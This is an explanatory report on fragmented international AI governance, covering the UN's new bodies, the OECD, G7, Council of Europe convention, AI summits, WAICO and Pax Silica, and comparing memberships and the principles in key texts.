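# Divided international talks on AI governance, and whether the United Nations can bring states to shared positions

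## What does it mean to say that international AI governance is fragmented?

International AI governance is the set of agreements, principles and institutions through which states try to shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. No single body has authority over it. Governments discuss it at the United Nations; the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies; the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies; and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. They also meet at a series of AI summits and, since July 2026, in WAICO, an organisation based in Shanghai. The United States and China hold direct talks as well.

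The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls the international response to AI fragmented, unevenly representative and overwhelmingly non-binding. These are separate criticisms, because a field with many forums can still include everyone, and a single forum might never produce a binding rule.

### What governments are trying to govern

The word AI covers several subjects, which different people negotiate in separate forums. Chesterman, reviewing a book by the governance researcher Matthijs Maas, distinguishes conventional AI (the ordinary civilian uses that most rules address), military AI, and advanced AI, which raises concerns about misuse, accidents and damage to whole systems. In policy documents, "frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

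States discuss military AI separately from civilian AI. Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an arms treaty. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of government experts there is discussing a binding ban on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The UN's general AI texts mostly leave weapons out. Both AI resolutions that the General Assembly adopted between March and July 2024 cover only civilian uses, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*.

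Access to AI is a separate subject, concerning who has the computing power, data and skilled people needed to use the technology. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, describes access as the one recurring theme at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, that looked able to produce commitments.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group set up by the Secretary-General, sets out a full case for governing AI beyond national law. Minerals and training data come from all over the world, and companies deploy general-purpose models in many countries at once, but a regulator's powers stop at the border. A country harmed by a foreign model can do little about the developer's decisions. The Advisory Body argues that the leading companies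 often have more direct influence over how people end up using AI than most countries acting alone. Competition makes this worse, because governments and companies may cut corners to keep up with rivals. Chesterman adds that companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest.

Chesterman identifies some limits to this argument. Most of what AI does still falls within existing jurisdictions, and states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and firms. Product liability and human rights law can handle many problems without a world body, such as deciding who pays when a hospital's diagnostic software fails. The global gap Chesterman sees is the lack of red lines for AI that humans could not control or contain. If that is right, the case for international rules is strong for frontier AI and much weaker for everyday uses. It is also stronger for small countries, which have little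 power over foreign companies.

### How states commit themselves

The strongest instrument is a treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it. A General Assembly resolution carries less legal weight, because the Assembly can recommend action to states but generally cannot order it. Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the Assembly, which can also set up new UN bodies. Soft law means principles, declarations and codes that states endorse without taking on a legal obligation.

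Engineers and companies, often alongside governments, write technical standards that specify how to build, measure or test a system. Standards are usually voluntary, but a law or a large customer can make one hard to avoid. The Advisory Body counted 3 AI-related standards from the main international standards organisations in 2018 and 117 by June 2024. It also found that those organisations had no agreed definition for many commonly used terms, including fairness, safety and transparency.

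Very little of this activity has produced binding law written for AI. In a survey of the UN system that it described as not exhaustive, the Advisory Body listed 27 instruments that may apply to AI, including the main human rights covenants and the Biological Weapons Convention, and 23 of them are binding. It also listed 29 documents specifically about AI, none of which is binding. Existing law may therefore cover a lot of AI, once governments and courts work out how it applies.

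A UN body can adopt a text by consensus, which means without a vote because no state formally objects, or by recorded vote, in which case the UN publishes whether each state voted yes, voted no or abstained. Drafts on economic and development questions go first to the General Assembly's Second Committee. The committee can only recommend them to the full Assembly, as it did with a batch of drafts in a United Nations report from the session that began in 2025.

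A state can let a text pass by consensus and still disown parts of it, so consensus does not show that every state agrees with the whole text. During that same session, according to a United Nations transcript, Argentina told the Second Committee that it dissociated itself from every paragraph inconsistent with its foreign policy, and that a note listing them would follow.

A recorded vote is firmer evidence of states' choices, though their reasons have to be found in speeches. In late November 2026 the committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. Canada, which voted against it, called its objections mainly procedural, EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft goes to the full Assembly in December, the Russian daily Коммерсантъ reported in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

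The committee approved 13 texts at that meeting, 12 of them by vote. The United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 16 Resolutions, including on Achieving Gender Equality* records that it approved 14 of 16 by consensus at a meeting in 2023. Two meetings are too few to establish a trend, but they show how much the committee's method of approval can vary.

### Fragmentation, regime complexes and forum shopping

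Governance of a subject is fragmented when several bodies make rules on it, and those bodies have different members and different rules and answer to no common authority. Political scientists describe this more exactly, using terms such as "regime". *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) follows the political scientist Stephen Krasner in defining a regime as, roughly, a set of norms, rules and procedures that gives states common expectations in some field.

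*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) defines a regime complex as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Its example is the ownership of seeds and plant genes. At least five sets of international rules affected this, including a convention on plant breeders' rights, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property and the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. They had different participants and were negotiated separately. An agreement in one forum did not apply in the others, and states had no agreed way to decide which rule took priority when rules conflicted.

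Raustiala and Victor expected such a structure to change how states bargain. Rules already in force elsewhere limit what negotiators can write. Different officials negotiate them on different timetables, so the rules come to contradict each other. To avoid glaring contradictions, negotiators often choose broad wording and leave its meaning to later practice. States also go forum shopping, taking an issue to the body most likely to give the result they want. How far they can do this depends partly on who belongs to each forum, how hard it is to join, and which issues are linked there.

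Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, found the same pattern in climate policy, which has a "loosely-coupled set of specific regimes" rather than an integrated regime. The degree of coupling varies, and a regime complex lies somewhere between one comprehensive institution and a set of unrelated arrangements.

AI governance fits the description reasonably well. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had already reached this conclusion and thought the major AI players would probably forum-shop because they want different things. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, is slightly more cautious and describes overlapping arrangements "resembling" a regime complex. Geith and two colleagues had earlier mapped more than a hundred institutions. According to the summary by Guey, Bougault and colleagues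 (2026) in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, they found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe, and only a weak division of labour. A state that likes none of the existing forums can also found a new one, and Guey and colleagues interpret China's proposal for WAICO this way.

Fragmentation is not by definition a fault. Cihon, Maas and Kemp treat centralisation as a set of trade-offs, many of which depend on how well states design the central body. The trouble may also have a deeper cause than the number of forums. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares how the United States, the European Union and China talk about AI as a security matter, and argues that the three are governing different things. It studies language, so it is weaker evidence about what regulators do. But if the argument holds, putting everyone in one forum would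 mostly bring the disagreement into that forum rather than resolve it.

### The 118 countries outside

The Advisory Body tried to measure who takes part. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members were in none of seven prominent AI initiatives. The seven were:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024)
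- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a body that a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020 (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI summit (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the summit after it (2024)

Seven countries were in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 24 were in at least three, and 44 were in one or two. Participation varied widely by region. All 29 countries in the UN's Western group took part in at least one, as did 22 of the 23 in the Eastern European group. But 25 of the 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean took part in none, as did 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 48 of the 54 in Africa.

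The Advisory Body counted a country only if the country itself had endorsed the relevant text. Membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. The Advisory Body also left out regional instruments and the UN's own texts.

Those choices affect the result. Only seven countries belong to the G7, so at most seven could have been in all seven initiatives. Leaving out UN texts has a much larger effect. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, and including it would have reduced the 118 to almost zero. The choices also leave out regional work. The Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) reports that regional forums representing 62% of the world's economy have taken their own flexible approach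 to AI safety.

The number is good evidence of how many governments are absent from a set of cross-regional groups, most of them led by rich countries. It does not show that those 118 governments have no position on AI or nowhere to state one. It is also becoming outdated, since nearly 170 states attended the Global Dialogue in July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!, although attending a meeting commits a government to less than endorsing a text does.

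### Four levels of agreement

Whether states agree about AI depends on the kind of agreement. A shared position is something they jointly accept, and it can exist at four levels: facts, wording, practice and binding rules.

States share facts when they accept the same account of what AI can do and what harm it causes. In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, released a Preliminary Report on risks and opportunities that could serve as such an account. The report would become a shared position only once governments start to base their arguments on it.

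States have shared wording when they accept the same text. In March 2024, for example, the General Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, though governments may have understood "trustworthy" differently.

Shared practice means that governments do the same things, such as running common tests or filing comparable incident reports, though their national rules can still differ. A small group of government bodies is attempting this through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in 2024. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes the aim as mutual recognition and harmonisation, so that a system can operate in several countries without a loss of safety or rights.

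The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is legally binding on the states that ratify it.

States do not have to reach these levels in order, and success at one is weak evidence about the others. Chesterman observes that climate change has a fairly clear scientific consensus, yet action on it remains difficult. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* describes AI governance as a case of "rhetorical convergence and operational fragmentation", which here amounts to agreement on wording without agreement on practice. Conversely, regulators can adopt the same test without any minister signing a declaration, and a widely used testing standard may change more than a treaty with few parties.

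### Main dates, 2019 to December 2026

International initiatives multiplied from 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The UN's current institutions came later. According to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), the Advisory Body's proposals helped inspire the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The Compact then called for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

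| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | OECD countries adopt AI principles, and G20 leaders commit to principles drawn from them |
| November 2021 | UNESCO's members adopt the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence |
| November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park |
| March 2024 | The General Assembly unanimously adopts resolution 78/265 on AI |
| September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its final report, UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact, and the Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature |
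| July 2025 | China proposes WAICO |
| August 2025 | The General Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus, in resolution 79/325 |
| July 2026 | The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva, the Scientific Panel releases its Preliminary Report, and states found WAICO in Shanghai |
| November 2026 | The Second Committee approves Russia's draft on AI governance in a divided vote |
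| December 2026 | The full General Assembly is due to take up the Russian draft |

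## Which bodies compete to set the terms, and who belongs to them?

Until 2026, rich democracies led most of the standing bodies that worked on AI outside the UN. China and the United States have since each gathered a large group, WAICO and Pax Silica respectively, but neither group has yet produced a common rule. The older bodies have produced more. They differ mostly in how much they can ask of a government, from filling in a questionnaire to ratifying a treaty.

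### The OECD and the G7

The OECD dates from 1961 and has 38 members. Its committees of national officials draft recommendations on AI, collect data and compare policies. None of this binds anyone, so the OECD's influence depends on governments copying the results. Governments have done this with its definition of an AI system, which it revised in November 2023. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use very similar wording, so they regulate roughly the same products. By 2024 the OECD's AI Principles had 47 adherents, including non-members such as Argentina, Brazil and Egypt.

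Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI as a separate body that would turn AI principles into projects. It started in June 2020 with 15 members and its own expert groups. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work, and the combined partnership had 44 members, including India, Senegal and Serbia.

The G7 has no secretariat, and the country that holds its presidency sets the agenda. Japan used its turn in May 2023 to start the Hiroshima AI Process, and that October the G7 leaders issued guiding principles and a non-binding code of conduct for companies and other organisations that develop advanced AI.

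Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme for the code. Developers answer a common seven-part questionnaire on matters such as how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and mark AI-made content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms. This is an early form of shared practice, because outsiders can compare companies' answers. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and companies that do not take part face no penalty. About fifty governments support the process through a "Friends Group", although the G7 wrote the texts.

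### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, has 46 member states and a long record of human rights treaties. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on AI with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Israel. States outside Europe can also join the convention.

The United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Israel were among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, on 5 September 2024. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. In the United States, a treaty normally needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, so the American signature is poor evidence of what the country will do.

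The convention is also less strict than its legal form suggests. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the convention's duties directly or address the risks by other means. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. These limits made it easier for governments with very different legal systems to sign. Parties are to meet regularly to review how they apply it. In late 2024, the organisation also published a voluntary method that governments and companies can use to assess an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

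### The safety institute network

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models or study how to test them. Nine countries and the EU, but not China, founded an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network's technical staff agree on a test, run it separately and compare results. The network has no treaty and cannot order a company to submit a model. In the first joint exercise, teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts missing from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which matters if one country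 is to accept another's tests. A later exercise examined leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year. Work on joint testing continued under the new name.

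### UNESCO and the ITU

Both of these UN agencies are much older than the UN's new AI bodies, and almost every state belongs to them. UNESCO dates from 1945. Its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is not legally binding, but members are expected to report on how they implement it. UNESCO's main practical tool is a readiness assessment, in which a national team answers a long set of questions about its country's laws, skills, data and infrastructure and produces a public report. Dozens of governments, many of them in Africa and Latin America, have taken part.

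When UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, the United States was not a member. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

The ITU began in 1865 as a union for telegraph services. Its 194 member states work with hundreds of companies and universities in study groups that write technical standards, usually by consensus. One standard, adopted in 2019, sets out how to build machine learning into 5G and later networks. Equipment makers often follow such standards so that their products work together. The ITU also runs AI for Good, an annual conference in Geneva that started in 2017.

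### The AI summits

The summits have no charter, secretariat or fixed membership. Each host decides whom to invite and leads the drafting of the closing text, which gives one government a lot of control over the agenda for a few months.

The United Kingdom held the first summit in the series, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of frontier AI, agreeing to identify safety risks of shared concern. The signatories were a wide group for a text on this subject, and included the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

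South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU named innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement. China took part in the ministers' session but did not endorse the statement. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made the most specific commitments. They promised to publish frameworks setting out when a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

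France held the third summit in the series on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron chaired it with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, which had started the series. The British government thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

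India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, focusing on access and economic development. This time the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the declaration, together with more than 80 other countries. The initiatives attached to it, such as a charter on spreading access to AI, are voluntary. Several leading developers also made voluntary promises to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Switzerland is to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

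The number of countries endorsing the main summit text roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, partly because more were invited. Over the same period, frontier risks went from being the whole agenda to being one item on it. The United States signed a text on safety in 2023, refused one on inclusion and governance in 2025, and accepted one on impact a year later. The summits have shown that rival powers can agree on wording, but which wording they accept depends heavily on the host and on who governs in Washington.

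### WAICO

Representatives of 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep the technology's development beneficial, safe and fair. WAICO is not part of the UN, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. Xinhua's description of WAICO as the first is fair only if it means a separate organisation with its own treaty,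 since the Global Partnership on AI is six years older.

WAICO has a Council of members that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The Council can set up working groups and subsidiary bodies, and admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Any state may join. In August 2026 WAICO was still settling its leadership, and its character will depend on such choices and on who pays for the Secretariat.

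SESEC lists three priorities for its work:

- capacity-building, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy
- a platform that matches countries' needs with suppliers, supports industrial uses of AI and encourages open-source development
- support for the UN, including help with carrying out the Global Digital Compact

The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a telecoms body of former Soviet states, describes a more technical role for WAICO. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. These functions may matter most, because a government that trains its engineers on Chinese models and buys equipment built to a common standard would find it expensive to change later, even if WAICO never adopted a binding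 rule. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad, and leaves open whether members will have a real say or will in effect adopt Chinese-led standards.

The 29 founders included ten African states, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

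A Chinese research centre quoted by SESEC estimates that these members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population estimate looks high, since recent national figures add up to about 40% of the world total. China alone accounts for more than two fifths of the members' combined population.

Unsurprisingly, the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and every EU member stayed out of WAICO in August. So did India, Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are three of the ten full members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies in which China is the biggest. WAICO therefore represents a large part of the developing world, but not all of it.

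WAICO includes governments that the older groups left out. In 2024, the UN's Advisory Body examined seven initiatives and found that only six African countries belonged to any of them. WAICO has 13 African members, so at least seven of them had been in none of those initiatives.

Signing is again only the first step. In November 2026 China's legislature approved the agreement, making China the first of what were by then 38 founding members to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Preparations for full operation were still under way. WAICO has a headquarters city, a treaty and many signatories, but no programme of its own to assess yet.

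### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments concerned with the supply chain behind AI, from mines and power plants to chips, data centres and models. It has no founding treaty. According to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD attended as guests.

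Pax Silica grew quickly. The EU signed the declaration on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. The signatories include India, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and Argentina. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, is only an observer.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* places no enforceable duty on its signatories, who "affirm", "encourage" and "intend". They want to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond together to dumping and overcapacity, and give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also support cooperation on enforcing national policies that protect sensitive technologies, which would cover export controls. The declaration mentions trustworthy AI systems once and does not address testing models or reporting incidents.

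Pax Silica still affects AI governance, because advanced chips are scarce and decisions about who can buy them help determine who can build frontier AI. The group has also moved into policy on AI itself. At its June 2026 summit the United States presented a separate statement on AI opportunity, which 35 countries had signed by August, ITIF reports. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, who leads the initiative, told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Another senior official there dismissed both the UN and WAICO as places to govern AI.

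Helberg wants the group to stay flexible and concentrate on projects. Helberg's examples, given to the news agency IANS in *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), were a logistics platform in Panama with $50 million in US aid, a course on advanced manufacturing designed with Stanford University, and an economic security zone in the Philippines. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm in mid-November that anyone had received an award for the Panama project, which is meant to use AI and cryptographic checks to verify cargo. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times found no record of how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

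On 15 November 2026 ten members, the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes it as a promise to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour. The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. They seem to be forming an inner circle that includes no EU member state.

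### Who sits where

The bodies differ in legal force as much as in membership, and the largest memberships mostly go with the weakest obligations.

| Body | Started AI work in this form | Members | Legal force | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, with the Global Partnership on AI | 2019; partnership 2020 | 38 OECD members; 44 in the partnership | Soft law | Common definitions, data and policy advice |
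| G7 Hiroshima process | 2023 | G7, with about fifty supporting governments | Soft law for companies | Code of conduct and public reporting by developers |
| Council of Europe convention | 2024 | Open to states in and outside Europe | Treaty, binding on states that ratify once in force | Protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Safety institute network | 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at the start | None | Joint testing of advanced models |
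| UNESCO | 2021 | Almost all states | Soft law | Ethics and national readiness |
| ITU | 2017 | 194 states, plus companies and universities | Voluntary standards | Technical standards and capacity-building |
| AI summits | 2023 | Whoever the host invites | Soft law | Political declarations and company promises |
| WAICO | 2026 | 37 states by August 2026 | Treaty creating an organisation | Capacity-building, industrial cooperation and standards |
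| Pax Silica | 2025 | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Political declaration | Supply chains for AI |

For the large powers, the pattern looks like this in the five bodies with a restricted or self-selected membership:

| | Global Partnership on AI | Signed Council of Europe convention | Founded safety institute network | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
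| China | no | no | no | yes | no |
| European Union | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Japan | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| United Kingdom | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| India | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Brazil | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Russia | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Indonesia | no | no | no | yes | no |
| South Africa | no | no | no | yes | no |

None of the five includes both the United States and China. Outside the UN's main bodies, both countries take part in talks on AI at the ITU, the G20, the AI summits and UNESCO, which the United States will leave in a few weeks.

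Several smaller and middle-sized states have joined competing groups. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Kenya helped found the safety institute network and then WAICO. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 and WAICO's agreement in 2026. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI. None of these groups requires its members to stay out of the others, so a government that wants chips from one side and training from the other has an obvious reason to join both. Joining both would become harder if either side made its technical standards or export rules a condition of membership.

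## Do the principles these bodies adopted say the same thing?

Governments can join rival bodies without much embarrassment partly because the bodies' principles sound alike. The OECD, the UN General Assembly and WAICO's founders all want AI that is trustworthy and centred on people. But the texts differ in whose interests they protect and how much risk they allow, and they leave governments free to choose on many practical questions. Many people conclude that the world already agrees on AI principles and only needs to apply them, but this is roughly true only of the wording.

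### Counting principles

The belief that AI principles are converging comes in large part from a 2019 study by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena at ETH Zurich. They collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI. To find them, they followed links from four web pages that listed such documents, searched Google for six English phrases such as "AI guidelines", and checked the references of what they found. Companies wrote 19 of the documents, government agencies 18, and intergovernmental or supranational organisations only eight.

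One researcher labelled every relevant passage without starting from a fixed list. This produced 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped labels with related meanings until they had eleven principles. These were the five most common:

| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Some of the labels grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
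| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, lack of bias, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution, bodily integrity |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Sustainability appeared in 14 and solidarity in 6.

The counts depend heavily on how recommendations are grouped. A document recommending secure software and one recommending that robots not injure people would both count towards non-maleficence. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom and what it covered, and how to carry it out. On transparency, some documents recommended that developers disclose source code, while others recommended that they disclose how they used data or what their systems could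 not do. Data protection offices and non-profit groups tended to propose audits, and companies tended to propose technical solutions. Some recommendations also conflict in practice. For example, larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but giving people more control over their data lets them withhold it.

The sample is also a poor guide to what governments think. American and British organisations issued 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had one of its own. The researchers included only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, so they missed anything available only in Chinese. Their search ended on 23 April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its principles, so the sample includes none of the seven texts compared below.

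A larger review in 2023, by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, examined 200 documents and identified 17 principles, of which transparency was again the most common. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) draws on 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. Counting principles across more documents gives more reliable results, but it can't show whether two governments mean the same thing by a word.

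### Seven texts side by side

The oldest of the main intergovernmental texts is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers revised in May 2024. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is the published version of the text its members adopted in November 2021. Between March and July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI. The United States introduced the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), resolution 78/265. China introduced the second, resolution 78/311, on capacity-building. The Global Digital Compact, from September 2024, has a chapter on AI. The other two texts are treaties: the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) and WAICO's founding agreement, whose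 articles the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) has summarised.

| Text | Does it bind states? | Does it rest on human rights law? | What does it mean by safety? | Does it promise access or technology transfer? | Does it exclude military use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | No | Yes, alongside democratic values | No "unreasonable" risk, including under foreseeable misuse | Sharing of knowledge "as appropriate" | Silent |
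| UNESCO recommendation | No | Yes, throughout | Preventing and eliminating "unwanted harms" | Advanced countries owe solidarity to the least advanced | No express exclusion, but it aims at peaceful use |
| Resolution 78/265 | No | Yes | No separate definition | Transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | Yes |
| Resolution 78/311 | No | Yes, but more briefly | No separate definition | Yes, this is its main subject | Yes |
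| Global Digital Compact | No | Yes | No separate definition, but it asks for human oversight | Training, and access to open models, data and computing power | Silent |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force for them | Yes, this is its purpose | Managing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Cooperation and exchange of information | Yes, it excludes national defence |
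| WAICO agreement | Yes, once in force, mainly on running the organisation | No known clause | "Safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI, with no known definition | Wider access is a main purpose | Yes |

The two treaties bind states to different things. The Council of Europe's convention requires governments, for example, to protect privacy in AI systems and give people a way to complain. In WAICO's agreement, the clauses about safe and accessible AI describe the organisation's purposes, while members' firmer obligations include paying annual contributions. Magliveras thinks WAICO could later adopt binding principles without negotiating another treaty. No state had ratified the Council of Europe's convention by August 2026, according to Magliveras. WAICO's agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect.

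The principles differ most clearly on human rights. Resolution 78/265 calls on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with international human rights law. UNESCO members went further and rejected the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Magliveras describes no human rights clause in WAICO's agreement, and neither China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs nor the RCC mentions one in its summary. But the Ministry describes WAICO as following the purposes of the UN Charter, which include promoting respect for human rights, so a member could still raise the subject. WAICO's founders also all belong to the UN, and none prevented the Assembly from adopting resolution 78/265, including its human rights language, without a vote.

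This difference affects the meaning of "human-centred". In the OECD principles, the phrase appears alongside individual rights such as privacy, autonomy and freedom from discrimination. In WAICO's agreement, as Magliveras summarises it, a human-centric approach goes together with making AI available to all. A government could pursue both aims, but it could also give millions of people access to an AI service that monitored them and still claim to be human-centred in WAICO's sense.

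The meaning of "non-discriminatory" also varies. UNESCO and the Council of Europe use it mainly to refer to the unbiased treatment of people. Resolution 78/311 calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, and WAICO's founders want an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI. In both cases, the word seems to refer largely to how countries treat one another's companies, so China can use it to argue against American export controls on chips.

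On access, none of the seven texts obliges a country to hand over technology. The phrase "on mutually agreed terms" means the owner can refuse, but it still gives developing countries something to cite, which may be why both sides can accept it.

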